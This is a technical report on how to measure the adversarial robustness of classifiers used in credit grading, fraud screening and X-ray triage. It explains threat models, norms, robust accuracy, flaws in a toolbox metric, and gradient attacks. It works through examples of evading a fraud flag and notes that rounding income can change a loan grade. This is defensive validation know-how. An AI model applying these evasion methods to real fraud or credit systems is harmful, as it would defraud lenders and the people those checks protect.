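# Empirical robustness metrics for classifiers used in regulated decisions

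## Classifiers in regulated decisions and how they are attacked

Empirical robustness metrics measure how well a classifier keeps to the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might assign a loan application a risk grade, pass or block a payment, or label an X-ray "critical" or "routine". A tester acts as the attacker, altering inputs, running the classifier on them, and recording how often the answer changes or how small an alteration is enough to change it. The metrics are empirical because they come from such tests, not from a mathematical proof that no small change can alter the answer.

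This report covers decisions that somebody has to approve and defend. Banks use classifiers to grant credit and to screen payments for fraud and money laundering. Insurers use them to price policies and check claims, identity services use them to match a face to a driver's licence, and hospitals use them to sort scans. In most of these settings, somebody gains from a wrong answer, and that person often supplies the input.

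### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

Two examples run through what follows, a loan model and a chest X-ray model.

The loan model comes from *Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues, 2018). LendingClub, an online lending platform, graded each applicant from A (about 5 to 8% interest) to G (25 to 29%). Its grading model is proprietary, so the researchers trained a neural network as a stand-in, using 421,095 applications from 2015. The network predicts the grade from 44 numerical fields, such as credit score or the ratio of debt to income, and 6 categorical fields, such as the applicant's state. On test data it gave the right grade 94.46% of the time.

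The X-ray model is CXRDetectAI, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared for sale on July 8, 2026. According to the company's summary, which the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter, the software looks for fluid (pleural effusion) and trapped air (pneumothorax) around the lung. It tags each image "critical" or "routine" so that specialists can read the urgent ones first, but it does not make the diagnosis.

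Both kinds of model first compute scores, then use them to choose a class. The loan network computes a score for each of the seven grades and assigns the grade with the highest score. A yes-or-no question needs only one score and a cut-off, called the decision threshold. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) describes a commercial X-ray system in routine use at a Turkish hospital. The system scores each of eight findings from 1 to 100 and counts any score above 50 as positive, a threshold chosen by the manufacturer.

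Choosing a threshold requires judging which errors are worse. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, compared 12 commercial products and explain that a lower threshold catches more sick people but also sends more healthy people for a confirmatory test. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, the same model reached 97% sensitivity and 79% specificity at one threshold, and 93% sensitivity and 87% specificity at another.

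Every possible input can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per field or pixel. The threshold divides that space into regions, one per answer, and the surface between two regions is the decision boundary. Two loan files that differ by a few dollars of income can lie on opposite sides of it. An attack changes an input so that it crosses the boundary. The score alone is a poor guide to how large that change must be. If the score falls steeply in some direction from an image scored 95, that image may lie closer to the boundary than one scored 60.

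### Who approves the model

In a bank, model validators check models independently of the people who built them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, calls this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing to force a change. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, and monitoring continues afterwards. The guidance also replaces a separate 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance, so one document now covers both kinds of model.

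Device regulators control which medical imaging classifiers reach the market. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counts 1,039 imaging tools among the more than 1,300 AI devices that the FDA has authorised. In the European Union, a conformity assessor checks a product against the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Depending on the product, that assessor is an outside body or the provider itself. No single body controls which classifiers are used in insurance or identity checks. An insurer's own staff may validate a pricing model, while a face-matching product may go to an outside laboratory.

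### Evasion and the threat model

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong or different answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Other attacks tamper with the training data (poisoning) or extract private data or the model itself. These attacks need different tests, and this report does not cover them further.

Evasion attacks predate the current wave of AI. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research field to 2004, when two groups showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get a spam email past a filter while keeping the email readable. Even earlier, researchers had fooled fingerprint readers with fakes made of plastic-like material. Attacks later became systematic. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, used a classifier's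 gradient, the slope of its score along each input, to find the most effective changes, and easily evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. Around the same time, another group found that image-recognition networks could also be fooled, by changes too small for a person to see.

Whether a model is "robust" depends on the assumed attacker. A threat model specifies what that attacker knows, can change, and wants.

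A loan applicant wants a better grade because moving up one grade can save 2 to 5 percentage points of interest. The applicant can restate income or ask for a slightly smaller loan, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. The applicant probably knows little about the model except that income and debt matter.

Someone who wants a healthy X-ray to be classified as diseased, say to support an insurance claim, must get access to the image somewhere between the scanner and the classifier. That access is hard to get, but an attacker who has it can change any pixel, which is far more freedom than the loan applicant has.

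Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, typically assuming that the attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) acknowledges that white-box assumptions are very strong. Testers still use them because they show how well a system withstands a worst-case adversary.

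Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows what task the classifier performs and has some idea of which features it uses, since otherwise they would not know what to change. Some systems return a numerical score, while others return only the final label. A score is much more useful to an attacker because it shows whether a change helped before the label flips. The Turkish X-ray system does both, since Damar and Yaman could obtain no numerical scores of 50 or below. An attacker trying to turn a positive scan negative could therefore watch the score fall to the boundary, while one working in the other direction would see nothing until the label changed.

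In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about how much access attackers have. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its outputs or not reach it at all, and published black-box attacks tended to assume more queries than such access would allow. A white-box result is therefore best read as a description of the model that only indirectly predicts what attackers will do to it.

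### Measuring the size of a change

A robustness test needs a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to the input. Without this limit every classifier would fail, because the attacker could replace a sick patient's X-ray with a healthy patient's, and the answer should then change. Sarkar and colleagues describe a change within a small enough budget as meaningless, in the sense that the true answer stays the same. If the classifier's answer changes anyway, the classifier is wrong.

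To compare a change with a budget, testers reduce the change to one number using a norm, a rule for measuring length. Three norms are common. Suppose an applicant raises the first of three fields in a loan file by 0.3, lowers the second by 0.4 and leaves the third unchanged.

- The L0 norm counts the altered fields: 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.5.
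- The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest single change: 0.4.

The choice of norm determines which attacks a test allows, so "robust at ε = 0.05" can't be interpreted without knowing the norm. If an attacker shifts every pixel of a 10,000-pixel X-ray image by 0.01, the change has an L0 norm of 10,000, an L2 norm of 1, and an L∞ norm of 0.01. An L∞ budget of 0.05 would allow this faint, image-wide change but exclude the loan applicant's, while an L0 budget of 2 would allow the applicant's change and exclude this one.

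A figure such as 0.3 also means nothing without its units. Pixels all share one brightness scale, but a loan file mixes dollars, ratios and credit scores, so a change of 0.3 in a dollar amount is not comparable to a change of 0.3 in a debt ratio. Sarkar and colleagues standardised each field, rescaling it so that steps of the same size are comparable across fields.

### Why test accuracy misses the problem

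The loan network's 94.46% looks reassuring. Yet when Sarkar and colleagues attacked it, changes averaging 1.3% per feature were enough to make it misclassify 95% of inputs. Not all of this took mathematical skill. One of their attacks ignored the gradient and altered only the ratio of loan to income, and it still worked quite well; they note that an applicant could change grade just by rounding the income or the loan amount. (The network was a stand-in from 2018, so the figures describe that network and not LendingClub's own system.)

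Both numbers can be true of one model because test accuracy is an average over inputs that nobody chose to fool the model. The tester takes files from the same pool as the training data and measures the share that the model gets right. The classifier can do badly in parts of the input space where ordinary files rarely fall without lowering that average much. An attacker starts from one particular file and searches for those parts.

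The evidence behind the X-ray clearance has the same limit. The company tested CXRDetectAI on 839 radiographs from past care, using three board-certified radiologists' readings as the correct answers. Sensitivity and specificity had to exceed 80%, and the area under the curve (the chance that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one) had to exceed 0.95. For pleural effusion, the results were 96.4%, 93.8% and 0.982. The FDA's published summary mentions no attack test, and results on ordinary images don't show how the software would treat an image that someone had doctored.

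A validator who compares classifiers only by their accuracy on clean data can pick the one that is less robust to attack. Biggio and Roli sketch two hypothetical classifiers, one of which is more accurate on clean data. Its accuracy drops faster as attacks get stronger, until the other classifier is the better choice.

The best-known remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains it on them with their correct labels. Training against stronger attacks tends to make the model more resistant. According to NIST, the method usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean data, and it requires more computation.

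### Noise, drift and attack

"Robustness" has a second meaning, and model documents do not always specify which one applies. Non-adversarial, or natural, robustness is robustness to changes that nobody designed, such as a grainy image, a new scanner, or a recession that alters who applies for loans. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) stress in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that evidence of robustness to one type of change does not establish robustness to another.

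Natural variation in inputs can seriously degrade a classifier's performance even without an attack. CXRDetectAI's specificity for pleural effusion was 97.9% on images from Samsung machines and 81.0% on those from Fujifilm machines. The company behind CXRDetectAI attributes the gap to how Fujifilm equipment renders images. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, one breast-screening model using the same threshold flagged 5.0% of cases on Philips machines and 23.5% on Siemens machines.

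Passing a noise test is weak evidence that a model can withstand attacks. If a model's score is the sum of 44 standardised fields, random noise of 0.1 up or down in each field mostly cancels out, and the score typically moves by about 0.1 × √44, or 0.66. An attacker who shifts every field by 0.1 in the same direction moves the score by 4.4. The ratio between the two is the square root of the number of inputs, so for an image with a million pixels the deliberate change is a thousand times as effective as noise of the same size. Real networks are not simple sums, but attacks on them are also more effective than noise because an attack concentrates the change in the direction that most affects the score, while noise spreads it over all directions.

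Drift, the gradual change of the data after a model goes into use, needs a separate check. The Federal Reserve guidance describes ongoing monitoring of whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. This works for drift because drift affects many cases at once and so changes the model's average performance. An attack may affect too few cases to change that average noticeably. If one applicant in 500 gets a doctored file past the loan model, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which ordinary monthly variation could easily hide.

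## What the metrics measure

Every empirical robustness metric starts from one number per input: the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier give a different answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define it for a classifier k and an input x as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

The minimal adversarial distance is the smallest ‖r‖ that changes the classifier's decision, where r is the change added to the input and ‖r‖ is its size in the chosen norm. It equals the distance from the input to the nearest decision boundary. A loan file with a distance of 0.3 keeps its grade under every change smaller than 0.3.

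### From distances to a curve

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right when the attacker may make any change up to size ε. The attack success rate is the remaining share. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues) computes the success rate at ε as the share of inputs whose distance, the size of the change needed to make the classifier wrong, is ε or less, and robust accuracy as one minus that. An input that the classifier already gets wrong needs no change, so its distance is 0. Robust accuracy at ε = 0 is therefore ordinary accuracy.

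Take a classifier, Model A, that gets five test inputs right. Their distances are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4.

| Budget ε | Robust accuracy of Model A |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 100% |
| from 1 to just below 2 | 60% |
| from 2 to just below 4 | 20% |
| 4 or more | 0% |

These values, plotted against ε, form a decreasing step function called the robustness evaluation curve. It holds the same information as the list of distances. The curve drops at each distance in the list by the share of inputs with that distance. It equals one minus the cumulative distribution function of the distances.

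Two common summaries come from the curve. The median distance is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to half or below, here 2. The mean distance is the area under the curve. For Model A the area is 1 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 2, and the mean of the five distances is also 2. The area equals the mean because each input adds one fifth to the curve's height from 0 up to that input's distance. An input with distance 4, for example, adds 4/5 to both the area and the mean.

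Models with the same mean distance can differ in robust accuracy. Suppose another model has a distance of 2 on all five inputs, which gives it the same mean as Model A. At a budget of 1, its robust accuracy is 100% and Model A's is 60%, but at a budget of 3, its robust accuracy is 0% and Model A's is 20%. Which model is safer depends on how much the attacker can change the input. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) criticise the mean for a different reason in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*. They call the average distance over a validation set a statistically weak measure and propose weighting inputs by their difficulty.

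Reports also differ in the denominator they use for accuracy under attack. The testing library HEART (2024) offers "robust accuracy", which divides by all inputs, and "adversarial accuracy", which divides only by the inputs that the model got right before the attack. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right and 600 of those are still right after the attack, its robust accuracy is 60% and its adversarial accuracy is 66.7%. Other sources use the names differently. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) uses "adversarial accuracy" for the version that divides by all inputs. A validator should therefore ask for the total number of inputs, the number the model got right before the attack, and the number of those it still got right afterward.

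### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Model A's distances were given, but computing them exactly for a large neural network is impractical, so a tester runs an attack and records the size of the change it finds. If the attack flips the answer with a change of size 3, the true distance is at most 3. It could be much less, because a smaller change in a direction the attack never tried might also flip the answer. If the attack finds nothing, the true distance could still be anything above 0.

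Measured distances are therefore equal to or larger than the true ones, the measured curve lies on or above the true curve, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Lower bounds need other methods, such as mathematical certification or a statistical estimate called CLEVER, which a later section covers.

A tester should therefore run several attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each input. Each additional attack either leaves the curve unchanged or moves it closer to the true curve. Cinà, Rony and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward or backward passes through the network per input, and used the smallest distance that any attack found as the best available estimate of the true distance.

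They then scored each attack by how close it came to that combined result. The score, called optimality, is

(a · ε₀ − area under this attack's curve) / (a · ε₀ − area under the combined curve)

where a is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. Suppose a clumsy attack on Model A needs changes twice as large as necessary. With a = 1 and ε₀ = 4, the area under its curve up to ε₀ is 3.2, while the area under the true curve is 2. The clumsy attack scores (4 − 3.2) / (4 − 2), or 40%.

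None of the 102 implementations reached 100% across the models, and versions of the same attack could score very differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, a strong attack called APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in the version in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used open-source library. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting. ART's version starts from five random points instead of the original's one, and the extra starts used up the allowance of passes before the attack could look for smaller changes. A larger allowance would presumably narrow the gap, but two validators could still each report a test "with APGD" and get very different curves for the same model. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that a model certified as robust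 with a weak attack may remain easy to fool with a better one.

### The formula in IBM's toolbox

ART also contains a function named "empirical robustness", so the phrase in a validation report may refer to one particular formula. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, give it as

ER = (1/|I|) Σ ‖ρ(x) − x‖ / ‖x‖, summed over the inputs x in I

Here ρ(x) is the attacked version of input x, and I is the set of inputs on which the attack changed the classifier's answer. Elsewhere the same document uses ρ(x) for the change alone, but that meaning doesn't work in this formula. ER is the average norm of the successful changes, each divided by the norm of its input. An ER of 0.05 means that successful changes averaged 5% of the input's norm.

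Nicolae and colleagues credit the measure to *DeepFool*, and the current *art.metrics* documentation page for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) still links to that paper. However, *DeepFool* averages over the whole test set, while ART's formula leaves out inputs on which the attack fails. The two averages agree in principle for the DeepFool attack, which moves each input step by step until the classifier's answer changes. They can differ for attacks with a size or step limit, which fail on some inputs. Even ART's version of DeepFool failed on about 15% of CIFAR-10 images in *AttackBench*, under the L2 norm and with no limit on the size of the change.

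Empirical robustness (ER) averages the relative size of the perturbation over only the inputs where the attack succeeds, so it leaves out the inputs on which the model resisted best. Suppose the attack succeeds on all five of Model A's inputs, and its ER is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.20. Model B is identical except that the attack on the fifth input fails. Model B is therefore more resistant, but its ER is lower, at (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.15.

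If no attack succeeds, the formula divides zero by zero. The AI governance company Holistic AI publishes a library with the same formula, and its *Source code* shows that the function returns 0.0 in that case. According to the library's guide, *Metrics*, a higher score means that the model is harder to fool, so a model that withstood every attack would get the worst possible score. ART's documentation does not specify what its function returns when no attack succeeds, so a tester should check before using it.

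A small example in Holistic AI's code shows the same fault. It scales two records up by 10%, the prediction changes for one of them, and the function returns 0.1. The function would also return 0.1 if both predictions had changed, so an empirical robustness score can't be interpreted without a success rate.

Other tools count failed attacks, but in different ways. According to Foolbox's *FAQ*, written for an older version of the attack library, a failed attack has infinite distance. Siedel and colleagues assign a failure the largest distance found on any other input. A tester could also assign a failure the largest size tried in the attack. The table applies each rule to Model B, assuming the failed attack on the fifth input stopped at size 8. Model A's mean distance is 2.0 under all four rules.

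| Rule for a failed attack | Value for the fifth input | Mean distance of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ART: leave it out | none | 1.5 |
| Siedel and colleagues: largest distance found elsewhere | 2 | 1.6 |
| Foolbox: infinity | infinite | infinite (the median is 2) |
| Largest size tried | 8 | 2.8 |

The first two rules rank Model B below Model A. The last rule ranks them correctly, but its value depends on where the tester stopped searching. The curve avoids this problem because it can end at size 8 and show that the search had not succeeded on 20% of inputs.

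A clumsier attack also raises ER. If the attack on Model A always makes changes twice as large as necessary, ER rises from 0.20 to 0.40 although the model is the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this effect on six image networks, using their own attack, DeepFool, and the cruder fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. The cruder attack made the networks look between 3.5 and 25 times as robust. It also reversed the ranking of two networks: CaffeNet looked more robust than GoogLeNet with DeepFool (0.0027 against 0.0019) but less robust with the fast gradient sign method (0.035 against 0.047).

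A weak attack raises ER by making larger changes than necessary and may lower it by failing on the hardest inputs. Readers cannot tell from the final number how large each effect was.

The set I includes every input whose answer changed, whether or not the new answer is wrong. If the loan model had given an applicant the wrong grade and the attack changed it to the right one, the attack would count as a success under ER. So would an attack that led to a worse grade, even though no applicant wants one.

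On standardised tabular data, dividing by ‖x‖ makes the most ordinary applicants look the most robust. Standardisation gives each field a mean of 0, so ‖x‖ measures how far an applicant is from average. A typical record with 44 standardised fields has a norm of about √44, or 6.6, while an applicant close to average in every field might have a norm of 1. If both change grade after a change of size 0.5, the typical record contributes 0.08 to ER and the near-average one contributes 0.5. An applicant who is exactly average in every field causes a division by zero. Images have a milder form of the problem, because the norm of an X-ray depends on whether it is stored as a positive or a negative. Siedel and colleagues avoid these problems by defining mean adversarial distance without the division.

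### Distance or a fixed budget

Most published tests report robust accuracy at one perturbation budget. Siedel and colleagues argue that the mean adversarial distance is more informative, because robust accuracy records only whether each attack succeeded. A model that misclassifies every input only when the perturbation nearly reaches the budget scores 0%, the same as a model that misclassifies every input after the slightest perturbation.

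One experiment compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one also trained on randomly distorted and noisy images. At an L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), which is common in image research, the standard model had a robust accuracy of 0% and the other 1.4%. The second model's mean L∞ distance was about twice the standard model's, at 0.0102 compared with 0.0052. The budget was about three times the larger distance and six times the smaller, so it was too large to show much difference between the models.

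It is less clear how much the difference would matter in practice. A stored 8-bit image can change only in steps of 1/255, or 0.0039, so the two means amount to about 1.3 and 2.6 brightness levels, and both models are easy to fool. Siedel and colleagues recommend the measure "at least" for comparing models with similar robust accuracy. It also showed a large improvement under the L2 norm, where the means were 0.15 and 0.31 for these two models and 1.78 for a third that had undergone adversarial training.

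Distance is harder to measure than success at a fixed budget, because the attack has to stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes. Siedel and colleagues found that ART's versions of the popular projected gradient descent attack ran until they had used the whole budget. Distances recorded this way mostly reproduce the budget the tester chose. ART's "empirical robustness" function is meant to stop attacks early, but in their tests it worked with only one attack, and the changes it found were larger than those found by competing methods. Siedel and colleagues wrote their own loop, which takes steps of 0.0003, checks the answer after each step and stops at the first change. They then ran a second attack on each image and kept the smaller change. Even so, they found no successful change for 4% of images on the adversarially trained model.

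The choice of metric depends on the threat model. If an applicant can plausibly overstate income by 10% and no more, robust accuracy at that limit measures what the validator needs to know, and extra distance beyond it has no value. Without a natural limit, any single budget is arbitrary. The full curve of robust accuracy against budget works in both cases, and a tester who already has the distances can produce it with little extra work.

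### Sampling error and attack weakness

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 test inputs survive an attack. Robust accuracy is 60%, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.6 ± 0.03

or about 57% to 63%. The interval covers one kind of error, the luck of which inputs ended up in the test set. It describes how the same attack, with the same settings, would do on other inputs from the same source.

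A confidence interval for robust accuracy applies only to the attack used in the test. If a classifier withstands one attack on 60% of 1,000 inputs, the interval is about 57% to 63%. If a stronger attack breaks half of the surviving inputs, robust accuracy drops to 30%, with an interval of 27% to 33%. Each interval is correct for its own attack, but the two do not overlap. Testing 4,000 inputs would halve the width of the first interval and leave the 30-point error unchanged. A narrow interval around a weak attack's result can therefore mislead more than a wide one, because it makes an overestimate of robustness look precise.

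If an attack fails in all 200 of 200 attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds on fewer than about 1.5% of such inputs. This result does not limit how often other attacks might succeed.

Whether the attack is too weak has to be checked separately. One check is to remove the budget. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always turn it into a different image, so the success rate should reach 100%, and a lower rate points to a fault in the attack or its settings. Cinà, Rony and colleagues reported the success rate without a budget for every implementation they tested. This check does not work for a loan file in which most fields are fixed, because even unlimited changes to the other fields may not change the grade. Two other checks are running the attack for more steps and adding a different attack. If either lowers the curve further, the earlier result overstated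 the classifier's robustness.

A comparison of two models should focus on the inputs where their results differ, rather than on whether their intervals overlap. Suppose 600 of 1,000 inputs survive on one model and 570 of the same inputs survive on another, so that the intervals overlap. If 30 inputs survive only on the first model and none only on the second, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. If 180 survive only on the first and 150 only on the second, the same gap of 30 could easily be luck. Testers should therefore keep the result for each input as well as the totals.

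### Rare classes

Standard and robust accuracy are both poor metrics when the class that matters is rare. Suppose a bank tests a fraud model on 100,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent. The model flags 160 of the frauds and wrongly flags 400 legitimate payments, so its accuracy is 99.56%. If an attacker then disguises the frauds so well that the model misses all 200, accuracy falls only to 99.40%. A model that flags nothing would score 99.80%, higher than the original model scored before the attack.

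Precision and recall show the failure because both fall to zero after the attack. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of frauds that the model flags, which is 80% (160 of 200) before the attack. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, which is 29% (160 of 560) before the attack. Specificity is much less informative here. It is 99.6% before the attack, even though 71% of the alerts are false, because the 400 false alarms are few compared with the 99,800 legitimate payments.

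Lowering the decision threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it summarises how well the model's scores separate fraud from legitimate payments. The area is 1 for a perfect model and about 0.002 for random scores, which is the share of frauds among all payments here. To measure robustness, the tester attacks only the frauds and recalculates the area.

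The attack for this test must push each fraud's score as low as the budget allows. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just past the threshold, which leaves the disguised frauds with higher scores than nearly all legitimate payments. In the example, the area would still be at least 0.12, about sixty times what random guessing would give, even though every fraud gets through. A validator should therefore also ask for recall at the threshold the bank uses.

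Precision also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If the tester balances the data so that half the payments are fraudulent, the same model's precision at the same threshold rises from 29% to over 99%. Areas under the precision-recall curve are therefore not comparable between test sets with different shares of fraud. Recall also has a larger sampling error when fraud is rare, because it is calculated only from the fraudulent payments. With 200 frauds among the 100,000 payments in the test, the 95% interval around a recall of 80% runs from about 74% to 86%.

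### Judging the metrics

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) lists five properties that a metric should have before anyone uses it to assess an AI model's risk. The paper does not apply the list to empirical robustness (ER).

A metric is monotonic if an improvement in the model shows up in the score. ER is not monotonic, as Model B's lower score shows. A true increase in distances never lowers robust accuracy, but it leaves robust accuracy unchanged if it happens entirely below or above the budget. Mean distance rises with every improvement, as long as the tester does not drop failed attacks or count them too low.

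A metric is meaningful if a difference between two scores indicates a difference in risk. Robust accuracy is easier to interpret this way than mean distance. If robust accuracy drops from 60% to 50%, the attacker can flip the classifier's decision on another tenth of the inputs, which a bank can translate into loans or payments. A drop in mean distance from 0.31 to 0.15 cannot be interpreted as a change in risk until someone relates those distances to what an attacker can do.

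A metric is valid if it measures what the assessor wants to know, and its validity depends mostly on the threat model. An L2 distance computed on a loan file is a valid measure of resistance to someone who can edit every field freely, but no applicant can do that. Validity also suffers if developers change a model in a way that interferes with the attack without moving the decision boundary. Measured robust accuracy would then rise even though the model was as vulnerable as before, and ER could move in either direction.

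A reliable metric gives the same value for the same model, no matter who measures it. Robustness tests can fall far short of this, as the gap between two versions of APGD shows. A report should therefore name the attack, the library and its version, the settings and the number of steps. For metrics with a random element, Piorkowski and colleagues suggest taking the average and standard deviation of several measurements. For attacks, the tester should keep the smallest successful change from all runs instead of the average, because a change that succeeds in only one run out of ten is still a real weakness. The spread is still worth reporting, because large differences between runs suggest that the attack has not searched long enough.

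The remaining property, applicability, means that the metric works across different types of model, such as a decision tree and a neural network. The definitions of distance and robust accuracy apply to both, since they refer only to inputs and answers. But many of the strongest attacks need gradients, which a neural network has and a decision tree lacks. If a bank attacks its network with gradients and its tree with a method that uses only outputs, the tree may look more robust merely because the attack on it was weaker. Using the output-only method on both makes the comparison fairer, though it may still suit one type of model better, and the network will probably look more robust than it would in a white-box test.

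## How attacks search for a change of answer

A tester cannot try every possible change. Even if each pixel of a million-pixel X-ray could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2^1,000,000 combinations. An attack is a search method that tries a tiny fraction of these changes and uses the model's responses to choose what to try next.

Some attacks search for a wrong answer within a fixed budget, which gives robust accuracy at that budget only. Others search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, which gives a distance for each input. These distances are needed to compute the full curve, the mean distance and ART's "empirical robustness". Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require.

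| Attack | What it needs from the model | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | one gradient | a wrong answer within a budget |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD), Auto-PGD | a gradient at every step | a wrong answer within a budget |
| DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | a gradient at every step | the smallest change |
| Square Attack | scores | a wrong answer within a budget |
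| Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | final answers only | the smallest change |

A toy model flags a payment as fraud when the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b is above 0, where x₁ and x₂ are two standardised fields and b is a constant. If a fraudster's payment scores 2, the attack has to lower the score by at least 2 to avoid the flag.

### Staying within a budget

The fast gradient sign method changes every field by the full budget in a single step. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets more wrong. The sign of the loss's gradient shows, for each field, whether raising or lowering that field makes the answer worse:

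x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here L is the loss and y is the right answer. With ε = 0.3, the attack lowers both fields of the toy payment by 0.3. The score falls by 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1, to −0.1, and the payment gets through. The smallest budget that works is 2/7, or about 0.286. No other L∞ attack can do better on this model, because this one already moves each field as far as the budget allows in the direction that lowers the score.

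*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the method, argues that neural networks are nearly linear because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. A change that defeats a linear model should therefore also damage a network. The attack needs one forward and one backward pass. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change. On a curved model, the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to the model's behavior a full ε away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets the method left some inputs correctly classified even with a very large ε.

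Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the budget, the attack moves back to the nearest point inside it, which is called projection. For an L∞ budget, this means trimming each field's change to at most ε. With a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.1, the toy payment's score falls from 2 to 1.3, 0.6 and −0.1 over three steps. A fourth step would put each field 0.4 from its starting value, and the projection would bring it back to 0.3. Testers often run the attack from several random points inside the budget, because different starts can end in different places.

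The weak point of projected gradient descent (PGD) is the step size, which the tester has to choose. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the loss usually stops improving after a few steps and stays at a level that depends on the step size. Readers can therefore tell little about an attack's strength from a report that it used "1,000 steps of PGD".

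Auto-PGD adjusts the step size as it runs, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole budget, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and it did not halve the step size at that check. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the budget, and the smaller later steps refine the best result.

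The choice of loss can matter more than the step size. In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 image models, the best fixed-step version of PGD gave an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with the usual loss. Auto-PGD, which adapts the step size, gave 54.0% with the same loss and 48.5% with a different one.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right class. If a model's raw scores for three classes are 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is right, that probability is 98%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no decisions, but the probability then rounds to exactly 1, and in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, the gradient rounds to exactly 0. The attack has no direction to follow, so the model looks robust.

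Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

DLR = −(right class's score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 10, 6 and 2, the DLR loss is −4/8 = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if all three scores are multiplied by 100. On one network with 81.3% clean accuracy, robust accuracy was 79.7% when Auto-PGD used cross-entropy and 41.2% when it used a version of DLR aimed at particular wrong classes.

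The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss requires scores for at least three classes, and the version aimed at particular classes requires at least four. Many regulated decisions have only two answers, such as fraud or not fraud, so neither formula applies. A tester can instead attack the raw score, before the model converts it into a probability.

### Looking for the smallest change

DeepFool starts from the one case with an exact answer. If a model's score is linear, its decision boundary is flat, and the shortest way to a flat surface is straight towards it. For a score f(x) and weights w, the step is

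r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

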